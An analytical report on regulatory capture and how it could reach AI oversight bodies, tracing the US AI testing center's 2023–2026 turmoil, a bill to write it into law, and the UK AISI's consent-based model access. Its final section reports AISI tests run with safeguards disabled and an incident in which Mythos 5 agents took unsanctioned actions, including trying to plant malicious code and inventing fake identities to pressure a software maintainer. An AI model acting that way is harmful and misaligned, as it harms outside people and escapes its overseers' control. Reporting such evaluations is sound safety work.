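# Structural Defenses Against Regulatory Capture of AI Oversight Bodies

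## What regulatory capture is and how it could reach AI oversight bodies

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator consistently serves the firms it regulates, or another narrow group, instead of the public. Scholars developed the idea while studying railroads, trucking, airlines and banks. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because governments have opened offices that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. The US Commerce Department runs one, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026 ("the US center" for short). The United Kingdom runs another, the AI Security Institute (AISI).

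AI oversight bodies deal with a few rich companies, the frontier developers, that build the most capable models and know far more about them than any outsider. They also answer to politicians, who may have their own reasons to want a mild verdict. Structural defenses against capture are features of an oversight body's design rather than the good character of its staff. They cover who pays for it, whom it hires, where its officials may work afterwards, who checks its work, and whether it must justify its existence every few years.

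### From Stigler's theory to a stricter test

In the classic account of regulatory capture, *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." An industry can use the state's coercive power to get cash, barriers against new rivals, curbs on competing products, or enforced prices. Cash is often the least attractive because it draws new firms that take a share, so an industry with political influence will usually try to control entry. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not admitted a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Voters let this happen because each gains little by studying any one rule, while the firms it affects can hire people to work on it full time.

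Stigler tested the theory on state weight limits for trucks, which by 1930 were taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, weight limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (trucks threatened those less) and where the highways were better. The highway result is equally consistent with regulation in the public interest, since heavy trucks ruin poor roads. According to a critique in ProMarket, an online publication on economics and regulation, Stigler's evidence consisted of two brief case studies, and he himself called it a "modicum."

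Later definitions were broader. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) defines capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind, and reviews models of revolving doors (the movement of people between regulator and industry), lobbying through information, and coercive pressure. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adopts this definition and adds that capture is more likely when technology changes fast, industry knows more than its regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which are true of AI.

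A broad definition of capture takes in almost every contact between business and government. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should first state a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn. They should then show that policy shifted away from the public interest and toward the special interest. Finally, they should show that the interested group acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

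By this test, showing that an industry benefited from a decision or had a motive to influence it does not prove capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things." Scholars have long quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it contains only a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, which shielded existing stations from competitors. Moss and Carpenter write in the book's *Conclusion* that a closer look at the record turned up no sign of improper pressure from broadcasters, and that every major group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

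Carpenter and Moss accept that a standard this strict will miss some real capture. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the nearest American match, falls short on proof of the industry's action and intent. The standard is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about what the public interest is, including whether an AI office should chiefly prevent catastrophes, protect civil rights or speed adoption. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed and the president has signed. That helps where a legislature has written down an office's duties, but not where a department created the office by its own decision, because there is no such statute to judge it against.

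Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter define with a formula. Let B be a regulation's benefits, K its costs, and C the loss from capture. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K reaches some cutoff η. Capture is strong if B − K − C falls below η, and weak otherwise. Suppose benefits are 100, costs are 60, and the cutoff is zero. If capture destroys 30, the regulation is still worth 10, and the sensible response is to repair it. If capture destroys 50, the public is worse off than with no regulation, and the sensible response is to abolish or replace it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

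In Stigler's account, firms want regulation that keeps rivals out. But firms can also capture a regulator to get rules weakened or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and they think it is now probably the more common kind.

### The channels

Money is the most obvious route to capture. A regulator funded by industry fees has a reason to please the firms that pay them, especially if they can switch to another regulator and take their fees with them. Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, the Office of Thrift Supervision, one of four main US banking agencies, appeared to court fee-paying "customers" with the promise of lax regulation (Kwak, 2014, *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*).

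The prospect of a later job can capture an official without any payment. De Chiara and Schwarz, in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, use a formal model to show why a firm may prefer this to a bribe. Unlike a bribe, a lucrative hire is public, so every official still in office learns that the firm rewards those who favor it, and the practice can become an unspoken norm. Federal employees seem to value such prospects, since Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found their salaries clustered just below the level at which limits on later employment begin. In AI, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, point to Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital transition, who became a shareholder in and adviser to the French developer Mistral.

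Regulators can also be captured because they depend on firms for information. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, let the major investment banks use their own internal models to calculate their net capital, the cushion they hold against losses. The commission received new oversight powers in return but, Kwak writes, left them essentially unused. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose chapter Moss and Carpenter summarize, shows that in a very complex field even a benevolent agency may favor industry because it lacks the expertise to do otherwise. An AI evaluator is in a similar position when it relies on the developer's goodwill for pre-deployment access, the chance to use a model before release. The dependence grows when a regulator delegates part of the checking to the firm's own employees.

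Kwak focuses on shared outlook, which he calls cultural capture. He argues that regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social circle. Much of his evidence comes from laboratory experiments. In one, participants offered more money to people whom the organizers had labeled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were in effect random. Kwak also describes a visit to a large bank by staff setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. A bank executive introduced himself to a person he took for one of the visitors, and the person replied, "No, I'm one of you." That person worked for the bank's regular regulator. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that such sympathies decided a policy, because every belief has several possible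 sources.

An industry can influence an agency through politicians, as when firms support legislators who then press the agency through the committee that oversees it. But politicians also act for their own reasons. Moss and Carpenter cite a study of mine safety by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who found that political appointees measurably changed what the regulator did, beyond the influence of the mining industry.

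### When the captor is a faction

Carpenter and Moss define capture in terms of industry but allow that another interest could take its place. They recall James Madison's warning against factions: groups of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a passion or interest that runs against the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. When a faction captures an agency, the beneficiary is a party, a president or a circle of officials. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) notes that proposals for governing AI rarely address this possibility. As a warning, it cites the White House's revocation of an earlier executive order on AI and the conversion of the US safety institute into CAISI.

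A rule against industry influence may do nothing to prevent this kind of capture. A cooling-off rule, which bars former officials from working or lobbying for regulated firms for a set time, does little to restrain an appointee who hopes the president will promote them. Replacing industry fees with a yearly appropriation makes an oversight body less dependent on industry but more dependent on the government. A government can also remove an office's head, as happened at the US center.

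It is also harder to say when capture by a faction has occurred. Elected governments are entitled to change policy, and Carpenter and Moss think deregulation that voters have approved is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency on its own. A new mandate for an agency after an election is therefore weak evidence of capture. The case would be much clearer if an office's legal duties stayed the same but its managers buried test results that embarrassed the government.

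The table sets each defense against the channel it should close, and then against a faction in power.

| Defense | Channel it should close | Likely effect on a faction |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off rule | Future jobs | Little, since loyalists seek political rewards |
| Funding that does not depend on industry | Money | Can make matters worse if politicians set the budget each year |
| In-house technical staff | Dependence on firms for information | Some, if politicians cannot easily dismiss the staff |
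| Rotation of inspectors among firms | Shared outlook | None, and managers could use it to move an unwelcome inspector |
| Public advocate (an office funded to argue for consumers or the public) | Information and shared outlook | Some, if the advocate's budget and appointment lie outside the faction's reach |
| Outside audit by inspectors general or legislative auditors | Any channel, after the fact, including political control | Potentially the most, but it depends on who can dismiss the auditor |
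| Sunset clause (the law or agency ends on a set date unless legislators renew it) | Slow drift through any channel | Cuts both ways, since a hostile majority can end an agency by doing nothing |
| Licensed verifier (a private organization with a government license to audit AI developers) | Information | Some, unless officials use the license as a threat; if developers pay, the money channel reopens |

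Defenses are weakest against capture through a shared outlook between regulators and industry. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) matched 15 ways industry influences policy with possible remedies, but for group identity, relationship networks and status they could only call for further research. Kwak, however, suggests drawing regulators from more varied backgrounds and installing "devil's advocates" inside agencies.

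### What researchers have measured for AI

Wei and colleagues also provide an early account of the problem for AI, based on interviews with 17 policy experts from academia, government and civil society in the United States. Fifteen raised agenda-setting, meaning that companies steer which problems and measurements policymakers discuss. Thirteen raised direct advocacy, ten raised influence over academics, and nine raised control of information by companies. Wei and colleagues count seven each for status and for influence through the media. The experts worried mainly about absent or weak AI regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals at the expense of others, so their concerns were closer to corrosive capture than to Stigler's barriers. The counts show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how often companies use it or whether it works, and the sample included no one from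 industry.

Birhane and colleagues looked for instances of capture in news articles. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months, discussed news reports and built a taxonomy of 27 capture mechanisms in five categories. The team then applied it to 100 articles. Twenty-five came at random from a set that researchers had shared in a private forum. The team narrowed 24,629 search results down to the other 75, all Reuters stories from three periods around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people labeled each article and then resolved their disagreements.

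They identified 249 instances, 79 in the stories they had collected (about 3.2 per article) and 170 in the Reuters stories (about 2.3 per article). Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the collected stories and 3 percent of the Reuters stories, and the revolving door in 24 percent and 5 percent. These large gaps suggest that the choice of articles affected the results considerably. Agreement between the two labelers was also low. Before discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

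A deeper limit of news counts is that reporters cover what is public and new, so the counts include lawsuits but miss quiet understandings between officials and their future employers. Many of the instances would also fail the Carpenter and Moss test. Apart from the shaping of public discussion, the most common category was evasion of law, such as alleged breaches of copyright or privacy rules, and a company that breaks a privacy law does not necessarily influence its regulator. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its effect on regulation, so their conclusion that policymakers should treat it as an emergency rests on more than their counts. The study does provide a catalog of tactics with documented examples, and it suggests that governments often repeat industry's framing themselves.

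### Influence that is not capture, and evidence that is strong

Companies can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that they know things regulators need to know. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, particularly in AI, because it gives officials technical expertise and a better view of what firms are doing. McCarty likewise argues that relying on industry's information may serve the public better than either banning a complex activity or leaving it unregulated. A rule that a firm likes is also not necessarily a result of capture. Large textile firms stopped opposing limits on cotton dust once they had complied. One economist attributed this to the barrier that the rules raised against newcomers, but inertia or broad public support would also explain it. Accusations of capture can be a lobbying tool, and Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity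 of some made by companies that stand to gain from them.

Comparing similar states would settle such arguments. Suppose one state gives its regulator a staff of engineers and a similar state does not. The estimated effect is the change in the first state's enforcement minus the change in the second's over the same years. The subtraction matters because legislatures tend to reform agencies after scandals, when enforcement would have risen anyway, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute that rise to the reform. Gordon and Hafer, for example, found that mine safety regulators were more aggressive after highly publicized disasters.

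Comparing different agencies at a single moment gives weaker evidence. In Carpenter and Moss's edited volume, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar attributes the independence of three US public health agencies partly to their scientific expertise, and contrasts them with the federal firearms bureau, which has been far less independent of gun dealers. But the health agencies and the firearms bureau also oversee different industries with different political allies, which could help explain the contrast. In 2006 Dal Bó called the evidence on the causes and consequences of capture scarce, and several years later Moss and Carpenter still thought he was broadly right. AI oversight has added little evidence so far, because AI testing offices are few and date only from 2023. Older regulators have decades of records, but legislatures have seldom changed one feature of an agency while leaving the rest alone,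 so the effect of any single feature is hard to isolate.

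## The US government's AI testing center, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, the US government's AI testing center changed its name twice, lost two directors in four months and stopped publishing its own model assessments. Congress had not created the center by statute, so the administration could rename it, replace its head or halt its reports without a vote in Congress.

### From safety institute to CAISSI

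The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the institute's job was to lead federal work on AI safety and trust, including evaluating advanced models. Developers took part voluntarily. Members of Congress from both parties had early doubts. COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding* reports that the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Science Committee asked NIST how it would fund research for the institute and maintain the quality of that research, in a field they thought lacked rigorous criticism.

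In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said the new name reflected a shift toward innovation and standards. Much of the center's work continued as before, and it published critical evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. Changing an agency's name and emphasis is an ordinary thing for a newly elected administration to do.

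In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director and lost the job four days later. The White House intervened partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Some officials gave the Wall Street Journal the same explanation, in a story that Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The removal does not appear to have been a general safeguard against industry influence. Neither article gives a broader concern about conflicts of interest as the motive, and the center kept Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety.

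Chris Fall took over the center. In May it followed White House instructions to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the center to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the president's June 2 order on early access to new models. That order assigned classified testing of cyber abilities to the Treasury and two security agencies. Some officials complained that it gave a new group work the center was already doing. The center kept testing models and advising agencies in private.

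Objections came from the president's own party too. On June 26 the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the center publish its findings as far as possible, because outside researchers and companies build on them. Despite the halt, in July the center and its British counterpart released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

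Fall resigned that same month, three months into the job, leaving the center without a permanent head, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The administration gave no reason, according to Collins (2026) in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the center's acting director.

On August 13 Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify by September 1 the loss of both directors, the deleted agreements and the blocked reports. Citing press coverage, Khanna wrote that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, though in Fall's case this remains an allegation.

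Khanna's most useful point concerned the administration's own AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the center to test Chinese models for censorship and for alignment with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate." Press reports said the center had dropped this subject from its latest published evaluations. There is no statute to judge the center against, but the Action Plan is a written instruction from the government now in power, so a departure from it is more telling than a departure from the Biden administration's goals. Still, "as appropriate" gives officials wide discretion over what to publish, and Khanna offered no evidence of why the results stopped appearing.

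The center took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* describes the change. On October 12, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. According to the summary CNA carried, they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick, whose department stood to lose control, had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier.

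On November 8, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A White House statement did not address specific questions about the center.

### What the center lacks in law

FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, noted in June that the center "lacks a formal authorization from Congress." Congress funds it each year through NIST's budget, but no statute establishes it or defines its duties, so a Commerce secretary can rename, move or close it.

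The center's director has no fixed term, and no law limits the grounds for dismissal. Commissioners at some regulatory agencies have traditionally had both protections. A director who can lose the job in four days has good reason to consider how the White House will react to a finding, even if nobody gives an order about it.

The center has no legal right to publish either. Cairncross and his colleagues could stop its reports with an instruction they were not obliged to announce or explain. The public learned of the halt because people inside the government talked to a newspaper.

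Neither federal agencies nor developers have any legal duty to act on the center's findings, published or not, according to Transformer. The center cannot order a developer to submit a model, fix a flaw or delay a release, so its influence depends on whether the people who can do these things ask for its opinion.

### On the edge of the June 2026 decisions

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department invoked a rarely used power to order Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The government cited an undisclosed security concern, which later accounts described as only a narrow jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. Five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate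 (2026) laid out these dates in a letter of August 3. The department restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted partners on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Also on June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration.

The center is part of the Commerce Department, which signed the order, but Transformer found that the center played only a peripheral role in the Anthropic controls and in the delay and later approval of GPT-5.6. Fall received a briefing on the Anthropic model's abilities, and his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday. The decision came out of a contest among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the venture capitalist David Sacks and several business leaders. Bessent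 and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to restore access.

This account relies on press reports and unnamed sources, and the center may have had more influence in private than was reported. A published assessment would help settle this by letting outsiders compare the center's findings with the government's decision. With publication halted, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials overrode the center, agreed with it or never read its work.

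OpenAI's public documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that the center found. The center's testing may have been weaker, or the center may have sent its findings only to other agencies.

The five senators accepted that the administration might have been responding to real security concerns, but they objected to the process and warned that customers who cannot predict when a US model will disappear may turn to Chinese ones. They asked which agencies decide, what part the center plays, what standards apply and how a company can contest a decision. They had to ask in August what role the government's main testing office had played in decisions made in June, which is good evidence that the role had no settled definition.

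### Budget and staff

Published figures for the center's budget differ because they count different things. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. It received the same amount in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) compared this with $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement work and $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole, so the center received about half a percent of NIST's funding.

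Transformer puts the center's funds for the year at about $15 million. About a third of that was borrowed from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pool for technology projects. The full loan was $10 million, spread over two years.

The same choice explains why the two comparisons with Britain differ. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times the center's funding, while AP puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Six times $15 million is $90 million, and eight times $10 million is $80 million, so both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

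Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as the center. The center still has a strong technical reputation. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources," because the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies. He proposed bringing in talented people for "tours of duty." That would reduce the center's dependence on developers for expertise, but people on short appointments may expect to work for a developer afterwards.

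### The White House's reasons and OpenAI's

The administration's first argument for closer control is coordination. A White House official told The Information that problems working with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made. The June episode partly supports this argument, because the center was testing models while officials elsewhere decided what to do about them. Moving its leaders could close that gap. According to AP, some people also argue that being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money.

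There are also reasons for secrecy. An assessment of how well a model carries out cyberattacks may help attackers as well as defenders, and security agencies have expertise that a small civilian office does not. Budd, who wanted the center to publish, also praised the National Security Agency's skills and asked that the two work together. There is also no sign in the record that the whole White House wanted to abolish the center. In January, months before the halt, Kratsios had backed writing it into law, though he wanted it to focus on standards.

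The case is weakened because this kind of influence depends on who holds a White House post. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported that Cairncross, one of the two officials due to oversee the center's leaders, lost his position in November. When the center reports to officials informally, outsiders also cannot tell whether an instruction concerns coordination or findings. Critics who spoke to AP feared that the White House could alter or mute results in deference to the technology industry. A guaranteed seat in the government's discussions would give the center the same access without putting its staff under the officials whose policies its findings might embarrass.

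In June 2026 OpenAI published a policy blueprint calling for the center to have more resources and responsibilities, and it talked to officials about preserving the center's power, according to the Hindustan Times version of the Journal's story. OpenAI, one of the largest developers, was defending the center while the White House restricted it, whereas a simple theory of industry capture predicts that the largest developers would want the center weak or silent. This counts against the idea that developers as a group brought about the halt. It fits capture by a faction better, although a dispute between agencies over who should control testing would produce much the same events.

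OpenAI's support does not show that the center is free of industry influence. The center cannot regulate OpenAI, tests its models by agreement and has dealt with the company since the Biden administration. Under the alternative in June, national-security officials might have judged a model risky and slowed its release. A company could prefer the center because it wants competent testing or because it wants the milder overseer. Support for compulsory testing by the center, with power to delay a release, would be better evidence that the company wants competent testing.

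Industry was not united either. Sacks, an investor who advised the president on AI, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow deployment. Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, left in June for a job at OpenAI, according to The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Official Abruptly Ditches White House*. His move is a clear example of the revolving door but weak evidence of capture, because his office had just halted the public work of a center that OpenAI was defending.

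### A bill to write the center into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), on June 18 with four cosponsors, one of them a Democrat. The table follows the rewritten text he offered in committee a week later, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). That text would keep the center inside NIST and rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

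| Subject | What the text provides | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Director | The Commerce secretary appoints a qualified person | No fixed term and no protection from dismissal |
| Testing | Developers may agree to classified or unclassified evaluations; the center also assesses models from foreign adversaries | Pre-deployment access still depends on developers' consent |
| Publication | The director "may" publish evaluations, following NIST's internal review where practicable | Discretion, with no duty to publish |
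| Confidentiality | The center needs a developer's consent to release information from it, and no government may use that information to regulate the related activity | Encourages developers to share, but limits what regulators can do with what they learn |
| Place in government | The director joins any White House interagency process on AI policy and may send assessments straight to the National Security Council | A guaranteed voice, though nobody must follow the advice |
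| Powers | No regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority | The center remains an adviser |
| Staff | Up to 15 technical experts outside normal federal hiring and pay rules, earning no more than the vice president | More expertise in-house; no cooling-off rule |
| Money | $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032 | Permission to spend, which Congress must still fund each year |
| Reporting | A yearly report to two committees on the budget, goals, staffing gaps and foreign competition | No requirement to list unpublished evaluations |
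| Relocation | The secretary "may" study moving the center out of NIST | Optional |
| Sunset clause | The section ends five years after enactment | A later Congress could end the center by doing nothing |

The bill would have changed less about the events of 2026 than its purpose suggests. A secretary could not have closed the center without Congress, and Fall would have had a right to take part in the interagency discussions about Anthropic's models. But the bill would not have kept Burns in the job. A director could have told Cairncross that the law leaves decisions about publication to the director, but a secretary who disliked that answer could have appointed someone else. A fixed term for the director and a duty to publish at least a summary of each evaluation, with exceptions for classified detail, would address these problems more directly.

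The confidentiality clause could matter as much as the one on publication. It covers information that a developer has "shared with or provided to" the director. It is unclear whether that includes results the center produces by testing the developer's model. If the clause is read broadly enough to include them, a developer could veto an unfavorable report about itself.

The optional study of moving the center bears on a conflict between promoting the AI industry and testing its products. Two people told Transformer that some lawmakers had considered putting the center in the Energy, State or War Department because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. A department that promotes an industry has a reason to prefer favorable test results for that industry's products, whoever runs the department. The bill would leave the center in Commerce.

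The committee approved the bill 29–0 on June 25. According to the House Science Committee, members added standards for AI agents, research on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs) and assessments of trends in AI that does AI research. Obernolte withdrew two of his own amendments, one to raise the budget to $100 million a year and one to let the center hire as many experts as it needed.

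Explanations for the lower budget differ. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" but said nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer's sources pointed to a House rule that stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was then $20 million for the center. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, said he favored more money but did not want to endanger the bill's progress, which is compatible with both accounts. At $20 million, the center would still have only about a quarter of the budget implied for AISI.

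The bill had not reached the House floor by September 17, when Obernolte hoped to combine it with related bills for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In late November he still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation, including the center, before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and plan more scrutiny of AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill does not pass by January 3, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

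The center may also face competition for the job. On November 10 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit powerful models for review before release. As MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains, the National Security Agency would conduct the reviews, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. Unlike Obernolte's bill, this one would oblige developers to heed a government tester, but the tester would be an intelligence agency rather than the center.

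## The UK AI Security Institute and testing that depends on developers' consent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more money and staff than the US center and has published more findings, but it too can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. The British government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It measures dangerous abilities in the most capable models, tries to break their safeguards, and gives away testing software that evaluators in other countries use.

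AISI's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million a year and growing. In October 2026 the government pledged another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than a year's current spending, but the yearly increase depends on how long the money has to last. AISI's technical team had just passed 30 researchers in May 2024. By December 2025 the UK government (2025) described its testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body in the world.

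Taxpayers fund AISI, so no developer can punish it by withholding fees, and its own researchers can judge developers' technical claims. But developers still control access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and that only legislation could change this. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached the same view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They wrote that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

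### Bills that might add a power

The closest thing to a power of compulsion is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government still planned to pass at the end of November, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Ministers tabled an amendment on AI on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its modest purpose as helping the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules and consultation are to follow.

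Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the same clause far more broadly. By her reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and penalize those that refuse. A developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier if, say, an energy company or a data center used its model. Even on this reading, the power would be poorly suited to testing before release, because a model has no customers in the energy industry until it is available. A month after the amendment appeared, the MPs still listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in British safeguards.

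Other proposals are further from becoming law. The MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill in September, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban superintelligent AI and monitor its precursors, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Private members' bills seldom pass without government support.

The MPs want a government bill in the next session of Parliament. The bill would create a regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit a model's deployment. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access," according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide what risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the evidence, and the regulator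 would enforce. This division is useful against capture because AISI's researchers could keep their working relationships with developers while a different office delivered unwelcome decisions.

### What access consists of

A tester who gets a model weeks before release with its filters switched off will learn far more than one with an ordinary account on release day. The terms of access that matter are the version of the model, the state of its safeguards, the time allowed, the information that comes with it, and the right to publish.

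Developers keep changing a model until they release it, so findings on an early version may not hold for the released one. AISI has had some unreleased versions, including a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, but not others. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a September letter in which AISI wrote that Anthropic, when it released Mythos 5.1 in 2026, made clear that no organization outside the United States had the model. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

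On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's report of the reversal, so the real gap may have been longer. On October 12 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted, did not list the others, so his speech does not show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

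Testing a model with its safeguards on shows whether they hold, while testing with them off shows what the model could do for someone who got past them. AISI had the deeper access needed for the second kind of test in its December report on two OpenAI models, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and ran both with their cyber safeguards disabled.

Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on a machine attached to the network, without a login for the company's systems, and had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research division's main administrator. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost per successful run of $429 and $168 respectively,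 while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off one Windows protection, and a configuration error let the models pose as machines already inside. The result is still far more informative than a test of the public product, which might have refused the task.

AISI has this kind of access to more than one company's models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its status as a "trusted testing partner" lets it disable developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking. OpenAI confirmed that AISI had tested its models with the classifiers disabled. The *Incident Report* also describes a July 2026 hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times on seven models with open internet access. In ten runs, the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions.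 In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. It has since tightened its controls, but the incident gives developers a respectable reason to offer less access.

Time with a model matters more as tests grow longer. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a tester with one week could complete fewer than four such runs back to back. Running several at once helps, but people must still read the transcripts and find errors like the one in the network's configuration. AISI has found that raising an agent's computing budget changes how capable it appears, so a rushed test tends to understate a model's abilities. The Zero Energy report is weak evidence about how early AISI gets models, since AISI had published other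 findings on GPT-6 Astra two months before.

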